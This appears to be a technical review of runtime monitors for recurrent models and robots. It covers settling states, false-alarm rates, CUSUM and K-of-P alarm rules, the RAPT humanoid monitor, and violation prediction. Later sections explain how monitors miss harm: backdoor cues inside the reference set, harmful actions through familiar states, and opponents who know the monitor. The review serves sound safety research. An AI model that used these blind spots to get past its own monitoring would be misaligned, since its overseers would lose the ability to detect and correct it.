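| Task | Answer taken from | States still moving | Settled states with a stable correct answer | Moving states with a stable correct answer |
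|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sudoku | Last state | 4.5% | 100.0% | 11.6% |
| Sudoku | Average over the run | 50.3% | 99.7% | 97.9% |
| Maze | Last state | 18.6% | 99.9% | 11.7% |
| Maze | Average over the run | 50.8% | 100.0% | 97.5% |

An alarm triggered by moving states would go off in about half of the averaging models' runs, and nearly all of those alarms would be false. The share of moving states varied widely between the three training runs, so a monitor calibrated on one copy of a model might not suit another.

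Averaging can also make a wrong answer look stable. When Inui and colleagues added it to the published Sudoku model without retraining the recurrent block, the states moved exactly as before. Among the moving states, the share whose answers changed fell from 96% to 17%, but 80% now kept the same wrong answer.

### Settled states with wrong answers

A network can have attractors for wrong answers as well as right ones. The Hierarchical Reasoning Model, a recursive model, has several fixed points, some of which are false solutions. *Are Your Reasoning Models Reasoning or Guessing?* (2026) concludes that the model stays at the first fixed point it reaches, usually the one closest to its starting state.

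Shi, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Input-Conditioned Search for Efficient Test-Time Scaling of Recursive Reasoners*, examined 4,320 Sudokus that one model failed to solve even with many extra rounds. The state was still moving irregularly in 4,073 cases and was almost motionless in 239, or 5.5%. An alarm triggered by a moving state would miss these 239. If the same share applied to the 125 puzzles that Krishna and colleagues' model left unsolved, about seven would have settled on a wrong answer, too few to show up in the median.

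Shi and colleagues added random disturbances to each of the 239 settled wrong states, 16 times at each of seven sizes, and ran the model for 64 more rounds. All 26,768 trials ended with the original wrong answer, even when the disturbance was about as large as the state itself. Returning to the same answer after a disturbance is therefore not evidence that the answer is right.

The researchers also found both correct and incorrect answers for each kind of motion. On one puzzle, the state repeated a cycle of seven rounds and gave a wrong answer, while on another it repeated a cycle of three and gave a correct one. They chose these examples as illustrations, so the examples don't show how common each case is.

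Changing the input worked better than disturbing the state. Shi and colleagues entered a tentative digit in an empty cell and ran the model again. In one case, the wrong state had been changing by less than a millionth of its size per round. With the extra digit, it changed by 22.5% in one round and then moved to a correct solution. They also proved that, in smaller Sudoku models, changing the input can remove a wrong attractor, just as an input above 0.53 removes the lower attractor in the one-unit example.

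They used this method to search for better answers, not to raise alarms. It increased Sudoku accuracy from 86.0% to 99.7% without using a program that checks solutions. A monitor could rerun a problem in an equivalent form, for example with the digits relabelled, and raise an alarm if the answers are inconsistent. For Sudoku, checking the answer against the rules is simpler and more reliable.

Stability may be most misleading on unfamiliar problems. Inui and colleagues tested another published model, trained on small mazes whose starting cell had only one exit. When the start had three exits, 57.9% of answers were wrong but stable over the last 101 rounds, and 16.8% kept changing. An alarm triggered by changing answers would have caught only 22% of these failures. The test measured the stability of the answers, not of the latent states.

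### What settling guarantees

Settling can guarantee that an answer will not change. Viakhirev, Borodin and colleagues (2026), in *Think Shallow, Solve Deep*, compare the total distance the state has left to travel with its distance from the nearest state that gives a different answer. If the remaining distance is shorter, the answer is final. Suppose the next step has length 0.1 and each later step is half as long as the one before. The remaining steps then total 0.2, so the answer cannot change if every state within 0.3 of the current one gives the same answer.

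A hidden state whose steps have become small can still travel far enough to change the answer. Steps of length 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on shrink towards zero, but their sum grows without limit. A monitor therefore needs to estimate how quickly the steps are shrinking, as well as their current size.

Viakhirev and colleagues trained many small models and classified each as settling, marginal or drifting. Of 164 models that had learned their tasks, 17 were settling. None of these lost more than 0.4 percentage points of accuracy when given extra rounds, while 30% of the marginal models and 22% of the drifting ones lost more than 10 points.

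But settling did not make the answers correct. Without the connections that represent a Sudoku's rows, columns and boxes, the model settled more strongly than any other version and solved no puzzles. Another version, without a connection that fed the puzzle back in at every round, learned to leave its state unchanged, so it settled at once and also solved no puzzles. Even the full model, which settled properly, solved only 34% of puzzles from the first difficulty level above its training data.

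### Language models that loop

Some language models also repeat a block of layers before producing each token. Viakhirev and colleagues examined one of them, Huginn-3.5B, and found that none of its 2,585 token trajectories settled, although its answers could still stop changing. On one arithmetic test, accuracy fell from 69% after eight repeats to zero after 32 or more, because the model produced the same wrong token for every input. A monitor that waited for a stable answer would have accepted that wrong answer.

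A much smaller model did settle. Logan (2026), in *Per-Token Fixed-Point Convergence in Depth-Recurrent Transformers*, measured how much the model's predicted probabilities changed from one round to the next. About 10% of tokens were still changing noticeably after eight rounds, but 0.1% were after 16. Stopping each token once its prediction stabilised took an average of 4.94 rounds and gave the same quality as running every token for eight. These results come from one model and one training run.

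This is evidence that settling can show when further computation is unnecessary, but it doesn't show that the predictions are right. After 16 rounds, when almost every token had settled, the model's perplexity was still about 25, so it remained very uncertain about the next token.

A settling score may also vary too little to identify difficult problems. *Monitoring latent reasoning in looped language models* (2026) counts a token as settled when its last steps are less than a quarter as long as its first. In six models, the last steps were 3% to 15% as long as the first, well below the cut-off, while in a seventh they were about half as long. The share of tokens that settled was almost the same at all five difficulty levels of a mathematics test. Whether a token settled therefore depended mainly on the model rather than the difficulty of the problem.

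## False alarms over long runs

A monitor that checks every step can raise a false alarm at any of them, so even a low false-alarm rate can produce many false alarms over a long run. If each normal step has a 0.1% chance of a false alarm, independent of the other steps, a run of 1,000 normal steps has a 63% chance of at least one (1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰). A robot monitor that runs 50 times a second makes 180,000 checks an hour. With a false-alarm rate of 0.01% in normal operation, it would raise an average of 18 false alarms an hour, or one every 200 seconds.

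To keep the chance of a false alarm in an hour at 1%, the same monitor would need a false-alarm rate of about one in 18 million steps. Verifying a rate this low with 95% confidence would take about 300 hours of normal operation without a false alarm.

These figures are only a guide, because a hidden state keeps much of its content from one step to the next, so false alarms tend to cluster. If 0.1% of normal steps again raise an alarm, but in bursts of 20, a burst occurs about once every 20,000 steps. About 5% of normal 1,000-step runs then have a false alarm, instead of 63%. Converting a rate per step into a rate per run requires knowing how long the bursts last.

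### When almost every run is normal

When bad runs are rare, most alarms can be false even if the monitor has a low false-alarm rate per run. Suppose 1 run in 1,000 is bad, and the monitor detects 95% of bad runs and raises false alarms in 1% of normal runs. Among 100,000 runs, it detects 95 of the 100 bad ones and flags 999 of the 99,900 normal ones, so about 9% of its 1,094 alarms are real.

Perfect detection would barely change this figure, but fewer false alarms would. The table gives the share of alarms that are real when the monitor detects 95% of bad runs:

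| Share of runs that are bad | False alarms in 1% of normal runs | False alarms in 0.1% of normal runs |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | 99% | 99.9% |
| 1 in 100 | 49% | 91% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 9% | 49% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.9% | 9% |

Researchers often test monitors on sets in which at least half the runs are bad. A monitor that looks almost perfect on such a set can still give mostly false alarms in use.

### Requiring several high scores

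A simple way to reduce false alarms is to raise an alarm only when at least K of the last P steps have exceeded the threshold. Yu and colleagues' rule for backdoored game agents, which required five such steps in a row, sets both K and P to 5. If 1% of normal steps exceed the threshold, independently of each other, the chance that at least 5 of 10 given steps do so is about one in 41 million.

Requiring K high scores before raising an alarm delays detection by at least K − 1 steps. Here the delay is four steps if every abnormal step exceeds the threshold. Weaker problems take longer to detect. If only 30% of abnormal steps exceed the threshold, a given set of ten has a 15% chance of containing at least five high scores.

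Correlation between scores weakens the rule, because a harmless burst of ten high scores satisfies it as easily as a real fault does. A navigation agent's long U-turn would also satisfy it, since the turn can keep a memory cell out of range for many steps.

*Model-Based Runtime Monitoring with Interactive Imitation Learning* (Liu, Dass and colleagues, 2023) uses a K-of-P rule to decide when a robot arm asks a person for help. The monitor simulates 200 possible futures, each ten steps long, and an LSTM classifier estimates whether they lead to failure. The robot asks for help if the classifier has flagged K of the past P states. Simulating future steps can make up for some of the delay that the rule adds. No experiment compared the monitor with and without the rule, so the results don't show how many false alarms it removed.

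Liu and colleagues also found that rival monitors based on ensemble disagreement raised many false alarms when the robot grasped or released an object. They attribute this to the demonstrations, which contained several valid ways to act at those moments. A K-of-P rule would not remove such alarms if the disagreement lasted several steps.

### Accumulating evidence with CUSUM

A K-of-P rule treats a score just above the threshold the same as one far above it. CUSUM, short for cumulative sum, uses the size of every score. Guo, Banerjee and colleagues (2024), in *Building Real-time Awareness of Out-of-distribution in Trajectory Prediction for Autonomous Vehicles*, applied it to networks that predict the paths of nearby vehicles. The update is:

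W_t = max(W_{t−1} + log[g(x_t)/f(x_t)], 0),  W_0 = 0

Here x_t is the score at step t, f is its probability density in normal operation, and g is its density after a change. W rises when the score is more likely under g than under f, and falls when it is less likely. The monitor raises an alarm when W reaches a threshold b. The floor at zero prevents a long normal period from building up a large negative total that would delay a later alarm.

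Suppose scores have a standard deviation of 1 and their mean rises from 0 to 1 when something goes wrong. The logarithm then simplifies to x_t − 0.5. In this invented run, the change comes at step 6 and b is 3:

| Step | Score | Added to W | W |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2 | −0.3 | 0 |
| 2 | −0.6 | −1.1 | 0 |
| 3 | 1.9 | 1.4 | 1.4 |
| 4 | −0.3 | −0.8 | 0.6 |
| 5 | 0.1 | −0.4 | 0.2 |
| 6 | 1.2 | 0.7 | 0.9 |
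| 7 | 0.7 | 0.2 | 1.1 |
| 8 | 1.6 | 1.1 | 2.2 |
| 9 | 0.9 | 0.4 | 2.6 |
| 10 | 1.4 | 0.9 | 3.5 (alarm) |

The highest score in the run, 1.9, comes from step 3, which is normal, so any threshold on single scores that caught the change would also flag that step. CUSUM detects the change on the fifth abnormal step.

For independent scores, a threshold of b guarantees an average of at least e^b steps before a false alarm. With b = 3, that is only about 20 steps. To average no more than one false alarm an hour at 50 checks a second, the monitor needs b = 12.1. The average detection delay is roughly b divided by the average amount each abnormal step adds. That amount is 0.5 here, so the delay is about 24 steps, or half a second. Reducing false alarms to one a day adds only about six steps to the delay. A threshold on single scores that allowed one false alarm an hour would take about 2,900 steps,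 or almost a minute, to detect the same change.

The designer rarely knows what scores will look like after a change. Guo and colleagues point out that an approximate model still works if the amount added to W is negative on average before the change and positive afterwards. If scores are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, and the designer assumes a shift of κ when the real shift is η, the average amount added after the change is κ(η − κ/2). The designer can therefore overestimate the shift by a factor of almost two, but beyond that W stops rising, so it is safest to design for the smallest shift that matters. In one of their tests the real shift was 2.5. A version designed for a shift of 1 detected it, while versions designed for 5 and 10 did not. The formula gives averages of 2, 0 and −25 for these three, although it is only a guide because the errors in that test followed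 a mixture of two normal distributions.

Correlation is a problem for CUSUM too. In the example above, a harmless burst of ten scores around 1.5 would add about 10 to W.

### Errors that come in bursts

*Latent Dynamics-Aware OOD Monitoring for Trajectory Prediction with Provable Guarantees* (Guo and Su, 2026) adapted this approach to bursts. Its monitor also checks networks that predict vehicle paths, but it uses only the prediction errors, not any hidden state. Even in ordinary traffic, these errors alternated between a low mode and a high mode, and the high mode typically lasted several steps. The paper is unclear about exactly how long, because it defines one figure as the probability of staying in the same mode but then discusses it as the probability of switching. For crowded pedestrian areas the figure is 0.91, which would mean an average stay of 11 steps on the first reading and 1.1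 on the second.

*Adaptive Multi-Mode Out-of-Distribution Detection for Trajectory Prediction in Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) had already given each mode its own error distribution. The new method, DC-MMD, also takes account of the order of the errors:

1. Divide the errors into blocks of 50, about five seconds at ten measurements a second.
2. Pair each error in the block with the one before it.
3. Measure the distance D between the distribution of these pairs and that of pairs from normal driving.
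4. Update W to max(W + D − ζ, 0), where ζ is a fixed offset, and raise an alarm when W exceeds b.

The method needs no model of what happens after a change. *Data-Driven Quickest Change Detection in (Hidden) Markov Models* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2022) provides its guarantees. Quickest change detection is the study of detecting changes as soon as possible for a given limit on false alarms. For the worst possible timing of the change, the average delay grows at most in proportion to the alarm threshold b, while the mean time to a false alarm grows at least exponentially with b. Raising b can therefore make false alarms much rarer while adding only a little delay. Ordinary CUSUM offers the same tradeoff, but this method does not require the errors to be independent.

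The guarantees still require the errors to come from a two-mode hidden Markov model whose transition probabilities are fixed and nonzero. The pairs must have a different distribution after the change, and ζ must be smaller than the distance between the two distributions. W must also tend to fall in normal driving. The experiments may not meet this last condition, because Guo and Su set ζ to the average of D on normal blocks. The average change in W before the floor applies is then zero, and the mean time to a false alarm would grow roughly with the square of b instead of exponentially.

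The measured delays, in steps, were shorter than those of most rivals:

| Method | Normally distributed errors | Errors with frequent extreme values |
|---|---|---|
| DC-MMD | 17.5 | 20.7 |
| CUSUM with two error modes | 26.9 | 34.4 |
| CUSUM with one normal distribution | 41.4 | 62.9 |

In a separate test with an unknown type of change, DC-MMD took 16.7 steps and the 2024 version of CUSUM designed for a minimum shift took 16.4, so DC-MMD had no advantage despite being newer.

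These delays are difficult to interpret. If the monitor updates W only at the end of each 50-step block, a change at the start of a block takes at least 50 steps to detect, yet every delay reported for DC-MMD is below 21. A footnote mentions sliding windows, which would allow earlier alarms, but the theorems cover separate blocks. The paper also gives the delays in the table at a mean time to false alarm of about 2, with no unit. If this means two steps, the monitor would be useless. If the 2 is a base-10 logarithm, the mean time is 100 steps, or ten seconds, still far too short for a car. Nobody can calculate a forecast's error until the forecast period has passed, and the reported delays do not appear to include this wait.

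When set to detect 95% of abnormal cases, DC-MMD also raised false alarms in 24% of normal cases on highways and 39% in dense city traffic. If these are shares of runs and 1 run in 1,000 is abnormal, only about 1 highway alarm in 250 would be real. The researchers created the abnormal cases by moving recorded vehicle positions by about half a metre on average, which more than doubled the prediction error.

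### Calibrating on whole runs

A designer can set the threshold from the peak scores of whole normal runs, as in conformal calibration, and so avoid converting a false-alarm rate per step into a rate per run. A burst of high scores then counts once, however long it lasts.

Longer runs need a higher threshold to keep the same false alarm rate per run, because they tend to have higher peaks. A threshold calibrated on short runs will therefore raise too many false alarms on long ones. Suppose the scores in normal runs are independent and Gaussian, with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and the target is a false alarm in 1% of these runs. The threshold is 3.7 for runs of 100 steps and 4.8 for runs of 10,000. A fault that raises the mean score to 4 exceeds the lower threshold on 61% of steps but the higher one on only 23%, so the average detection time rises from under two steps to more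 than four.

*Detecting and Explaining Robot Policy Failures from Sparse Internal Features* (2026) combines this calibration with accumulated evidence by including running averages over short, medium and long windows in its score. Its threshold allows a small, fixed share of successful runs to raise a false alarm. The same runs help fit the score and set the threshold, so the false-alarm rate on new runs could be higher.

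Thresholds can also become outdated as conditions change. The monitor in *Streaming Failure Forecasting* (2026) keeps updating its threshold after deployment. In one set of tests, when it updated only after successful runs, it raised false alarms in 8.2% of them and flagged 94.1% of failed runs. When it updated after every run, the false alarm rate fell to 0.5%, but it flagged only 29.4% of failed runs, probably because high scores from failed runs pushed the threshold up. The version that catches more failures needs a reliable way to determine which runs succeeded.

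### RAPT, a monitor for humanoid robots

*RAPT* (Munn, Tidd and colleagues, 2026) describes a monitor that checks a humanoid robot 50 times a second and is designed to raise very few false alarms. RAPT contains a recurrent network but does not monitor one. It reads about 140 signals from the robot's body, such as joint velocities, and in the walking task it can also use the robot's actions. It does not read the controller's hidden state, so it would miss a fault in the controller's memory until the fault affected the signals it reads.

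RAPT learns what normal movement looks like from simulated runs. It summarises the recent past in its own hidden state of 256 numbers, then uses this to reconstruct the current signals or, in the walking task, to predict the next ones. It gives each signal a mean and a standard deviation. The score is the negative logarithm of the probability density that the network assigned to the observed value. If a signal is 0.3 away from its expected value, the error adds 4.5 to the score when the expected standard deviation is 0.1, but only 0.5 when it is 0.3. Naturally noisy signals therefore cause fewer false alarms.

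The network trained on sequences of 50 steps, or one second, but in use it carries its hidden state through the whole run. Munn and colleagues report that the influence of older steps fades quickly. Otherwise, the monitor's own hidden state could drift into unfamiliar territory on long runs, as happened in the state-space language models, and cause false alarms.

A real robot differs from its simulation even when nothing is wrong, so thresholds from simulation would cause constant false alarms. The robot therefore first performs its task normally for a short time while RAPT records the highest scores. Afterwards, RAPT raises an alarm if any of these conditions holds:

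- one signal's score exceeds its recorded maximum by more than five standard deviations
- the average score exceeds its recorded maximum by more than three standard deviations
- a signal leaves its recorded range, widened at each end by 5% of its width in simulation and 20% on the real robot

For example, if a signal's highest recorded score is 6 and the standard deviation of its scores is 0.8, its threshold is 10. The margin is wide because any of the 140 signals could raise a false alarm at every step. The margin is a rule of thumb and doesn't guarantee a particular false alarm rate. Conformal calibration would need at least 199 normal runs to limit false alarms to 0.5% of runs.

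In simulation, the researchers used 4,096 robots for each task. Half of them behaved normally, and the other half had one of 15 kinds of fault, such as faulty sensors, altered physics or communication errors. The table shows the share of faulty runs that each monitor detected with false alarms in 0.5% of normal runs:

| Task | RAPT | Older LSTM-based monitor |
|---|---|---|
| Throwing | 72% | 30% |
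| Walking | 74% | 36% |
| First dance | 67% | 44% |
| Second dance | 75% | 42% |

The average AUROC was 0.92 for RAPT and 0.77 for the older monitor. This gap is much smaller than the one in the table because AUROC also includes thresholds that cause many more false alarms. The researchers fixed the false alarm rate at 0.5% to compare the monitors, so the comparison doesn't show that RAPT's calibration rule would achieve this rate on a new robot.

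Removing the range check raised RAPT's average detection rate from 72% to 75%. The range check raised false alarms of its own, which left less room for the recurrent model's alarms within the 0.5% limit. *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026) warns of the same risk for any system that raises an alarm when any of several detectors goes off.

Half the simulated runs were faulty, so a 72% detection rate and false alarms in 0.5% of normal runs mean 99% of alarms are real. If only 1 run in 1,000 were faulty, 13% of alarms would be real. False alarms can be harmful on a humanoid, because the operator may have set the robot to stop, step back or go into a controlled fall in response.

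The researchers ran 24 abnormal trials on the real robot, with disturbances such as pushes, soft ground, added weight and obstacles. The full system detected 18, the recurrent model alone 16, the range check alone 15 and the older monitor 12. The range check helped here because it caught large tilts and joint-limit violations, while the recurrent model caught wall contacts and small stumbles. RAPT also revealed a badly tuned wrist controller that range checks alone had missed.

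The monitor raised no false alarms in the normal trials, but there were only three. A monitor that raised a false alarm in half of all normal runs would still have a one-in-eight chance of passing this test. The deployments were also short, so the false-alarm rate over hours of normal use is unknown.

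## Unfamiliar but safe, familiar but harmful

A departure score measures how unfamiliar a state is, not how dangerous it is, so an alarm based on it can go off while the system is behaving safely and fail to go off while it is causing harm. *Safety Monitoring for Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems in Out-of-Distribution Scenarios* (Lin, Dutta and colleagues, 2025) objects to using unfamiliarity as a warning of danger for this reason, and proposes predicting breaches of a safety rule directly.

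In the table, "argued" marks examples that no experiment supports:

| | Safe behaviour | Harmful behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar state | Unchanged games, where the KL rule's false-alarm rate was 1% or less (measured) | A car on a slippery surface, where ensemble disagreement hardly changed before a crash (measured); a flipped memory that looks normal (argued); a backdoor whose cue appears in the reference set (argued) |
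| Unfamiliar state | The back of a door, which set off the KL rule (measured); a cart-pole controller under changed physics (measured, but on physical states) | An agent that crashed when moved from simulation to a real model car, where prediction error triggered retraining (measured) |

### A controller that coped with unfamiliar physics

In the cart-pole task, a controller pushes a cart left or right to balance a pole on it. Lin and colleagues trained a feedforward network with one hidden layer of 64 neurons to do this. Their safety rule required the pole to stay within 12 degrees of vertical, and the cart within 2.4 units of the centre, for 20 steps. They then varied gravity, the pole's length and the pole's mass, and ran 100 simulations for each setting.

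They measured familiarity by the likelihood of each trajectory under a density estimate fitted to training runs. They measured safety by how close the run came to breaking the rule:

margin = smallest value over 20 steps of min(12 − |angle|, 2.4 − |position|)

If the pole never tilts more than 5 degrees and the cart never strays more than 0.4 units, the margin is min(7, 2.0), or 2.0. A negative margin means a violation. The formula compares degrees with distance, so the pole's tilt affects the margin only beyond 9.6 degrees.

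In many settings, the likelihood fell sharply while the margin stayed high. On average, the controller handled changes in the pole's mass, but it did worse as gravity increased and in one range of pole lengths. An alarm based on likelihood would have flagged the dangerous settings along with many harmless ones.

This is good evidence that unfamiliar inputs need not cause failure, but it is weaker evidence about recurrent networks. The trajectories contained positions, angles and speeds, and the controller had no hidden state that could carry the effect of an unfamiliar input into later steps. The runs were also short. In the standard version of the task, 20 steps last 0.4 seconds, so a run in which the pole fell after one second would have counted as safe.

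### Predicting a violation directly

Lin and colleagues propose a monitor that predicts the system's next five states from its last five, then computes the safety margin of the predicted path. It subtracts an allowance for prediction error and raises an alarm if the result is negative. For example, if a car must stay at least 0.3 metres from every wall and its predicted path comes within 0.5 metres of one, the margin is 0.2 metres. The monitor raises no alarm with an allowance of 0.15 metres, but it does if recent errors increase the allowance to 0.25.

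The allowance comes from adaptive conformal prediction, the method Cao and Bansal used to adjust their robot filter. The monitor also saves the cases it predicted badly, groups them into clusters and trains a new predictor on each one. At run time, it uses the predictor whose cluster best matches the recent states.

The researchers tested the monitor on two simulated cars. One drove around a square of corridors using 21 laser distance readings, some of which they removed or corrupted with noise. The other had trained on a track with one other vehicle and now met up to five. In each cell below, the first figure is the share of violations detected and the second is the share of alarms that were real:

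| Test | Prediction alone | With adaptive allowance | With allowance and retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five laser readings missing | 48% / 100% | 56% / 92% | 94% / 76% |
| Strong noise | 79% / 97% | 96% / 61% | 98% / 79% |
| Five other vehicles | 82% / 71% | 97% / 54% | 98% / 59% |

With retraining, the alarms came an average of 4.75 to 4.93 steps before the violation, out of a possible five. But the retrained predictors had learned from data with the same disturbance. For a car that loses five laser readings for the first time, the 56% in the middle column is a fairer estimate. The paper doesn't specify whether the percentages are of steps or of collisions.

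With the paper's settings, the adaptive allowance covers the prediction error on at least about 79% of steps in a 200-step run, no matter how the data change. This share approaches 90% in longer runs. An ordinary conformal allowance, fixed in advance with the same 90% target, covered only 72% of cases under strong noise and 64% with five other vehicles.

This approach requires someone to write the safety rule as a formula, whereas a departure monitor needs only examples of normal runs. Lin and colleagues also assume that the rule never changes and that the monitor has error-free data on the map, the obstacles and the system's state. These conditions are easier to meet for collision avoidance than for text generation, since no simple formula separates harmful text from harmless text.

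Predicting violations doesn't remove the problem of unfamiliar data, because the predictor is also a learned model. *Neural Predictive Monitoring under Partial Observability* (2021) reports that an earlier monitor of this kind became less accurate when an anomaly appeared at run time, and rejected more of its own predictions as unreliable. A departure score could likewise show when not to trust the predicted margin. UNISafe already combines the two approaches.

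### Harm inside the reference set

A departure monitor only compares hidden states with those in its reference set. If the set contains harmful runs, similar runs will score low in future. Even if the set contains no harmful runs, the score stays low when the network produces a harmful action through states that ordinary runs also visit.

A few bad runs can also distort the threshold. Suppose a designer fits the score to clean data, then sets the threshold at the 95th-lowest peak score from 99 further runs to limit false alarms to 5% of normal runs. If four of the 99 runs contain an unnoticed fault and have the four highest peaks, the threshold still comes from a good run, and the monitor would flag all four. If ten runs are faulty and have the ten highest peaks, the threshold is the sixth-lowest of those ten, and the monitor would miss more than half of similar faults. If the faulty runs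 were also in the data used to fit the score, their scores would fall too, and changing the threshold might not help.

Contamination can also happen by accident, as with the navigation agent that sometimes switched goals without a cue.

Research on image classifiers gives some support to the second half of the argument, that harm can occur through ordinary states. Lamb and colleagues cite work that constructed adversarial examples on the data manifold. They concede that a denoising autoencoder trained only to reconstruct normal states could not protect against all such examples. Seo and colleagues similarly concede that their world model can make wrong predictions even for transitions that their score correctly rates as familiar.

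One remedy is to build the reference set only from vetted runs. Henzinger and colleagues did something similar by drawing their boxes around states from correctly classified images. A state typical of mistakes then falls outside the boxes, unless correct answers produce it too. Even without vetting, a rare trigger may be absent from the reference set by chance. If a trigger appears in one run in 10,000, a set of 1,000 runs has about a 90% chance of not containing it.

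Seo and colleagues tested something close to this reply on the task in which a robot arm pulls a block from a stack. They trained one filter and its world model only on successful demonstrations, without a failure classifier, so the filter could detect failures only as unfamiliar situations. It cut failures from 41% to 28% of runs, while the standard version of UNISafe cut them to 20%. They conclude that success-only data is not enough for complex tasks, but this filter still achieved about three-fifths of UNISafe's reduction in failures.

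The two filters also completed the task about equally often, in 71% and 72% of runs. UNISafe left 8% of runs unfinished, compared with 1% for the success-only filter, so its main advantage was that its unsuccessful runs more often ended in a stall rather than a fallen block. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of vetting, because the two filters used different world models and only UNISafe had a failure classifier.

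Vetting can also cause false alarms, because removing every doubtful run also removes rare harmless states, which the monitor will then flag. Its value depends on whether the harmful behaviour needs states that good behaviour never uses. The navigation agent's second goal apparently did, since its memory cells left their normal range, but a memory that flips from one normal value to another stays within states that good behaviour also uses.

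### Opponents who know the monitor

Most of the attack detection rates come from tests in which the attacker did not know about the monitor, as Le Mercier and colleagues acknowledge for CLASP. Lamb and colleagues tested attacks that took their autoencoder into account, but only on feedforward image classifiers, so those results don't apply to the drift score on the Text8 language model.

Some researchers have tested monitors of sequential systems against informed opponents, including Bonetto for Mamba, and Guo and Huang for game agents. The results ranged from a clear loss of accuracy to attacks that mostly failed, which is too little evidence to estimate how a hidden-state monitor would perform against a determined opponent. Detection rates from the other tests are best treated as optimistic for such an opponent, but they remain relevant to accidental faults.

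### What a fair test needs

A fair test includes kinds of failure that were not used to build the monitor. CLASP's document F1 fell from 99.3% to 82.2% on the least familiar family of attacks, and a test on known attacks alone would not have shown this drop. The designer should also fix the score and the threshold before seeing the new failures. Zollicoffer and colleagues warn of experimenter bias, because researchers who test a novelty detector know in advance what the novelties will be. They report developing their two methods before choosing the Atari games and simulated bodies as tests, but they tuned the threshold of their picture comparison for each environment.

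The test also needs harmless novelty as a control. Zollicoffer and colleagues measured false alarms only in unchanged games and treated every alteration as something to detect. One alteration gave the player in SeaQuest unlimited oxygen, which removes a danger, and the KL rule flagged it almost immediately. This is correct if the goal is to detect change, but it would be a false alarm if the goal is safety, unless the unfamiliar screen made the agent play worse.

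Leaving out this control can make a monitor look much better than it is. Suppose a monitor flags 95% of harmful runs, 90% of harmless but unfamiliar runs and 1% of ordinary runs. If 1,000 runs include 5 harmful ones, 50 harmless but unfamiliar ones and 945 ordinary ones, only about 8% of its alarms are for harmful runs. A test that replaced the 50 unfamiliar runs with ordinary ones would put that figure at about 32%. The matched harmless passages in CLASP's test are a good model for this control.

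A hidden-state monitor should also outperform a simple rule that uses only inputs or outputs. *Automata from Agent Traces* (2026) describes such a rule for software agents, which replays an agent's actions through a state machine and raises an alarm if the agent keeps cycling through the same states or stays in one state for five steps. At a strict setting, every alarm was correct, but the rule caught only 11.3% of failures. At a looser setting, it caught 85.2% of failures, and 86.4% of its alarms were correct. Replaying a whole run takes 0.006 milliseconds and requires no trained model.

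Even these figures need to be compared with the share of all runs that fail. On one set of coding runs, the rule reached an F1 of 0.904 but a lift of only 1.02. Lift usually means the share of alarms that are correct, divided by the share of all runs that fail. If the paper uses it this way, an alarm on those runs was barely more likely to be correct than a flag placed at random.

The results should count whole runs and reflect how rare failures are in use. A test needs about 300 normal runs without a false alarm to show, with 95% confidence, that the false-alarm rate is below 1% of runs. Harmless but unfamiliar runs need a separate count, since a low false-alarm rate on ordinary runs doesn't show how often the monitor flags unfamiliar ones.

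Among monitors for recurrent language models, CLASP had the test closest to this design, with unfamiliar attacks, matched harmless passages and results for whole documents. But Le Mercier and colleagues' main results don't compare CLASP with a filter that reads only the text, so they don't show how much the signals from inside Mamba contribute.
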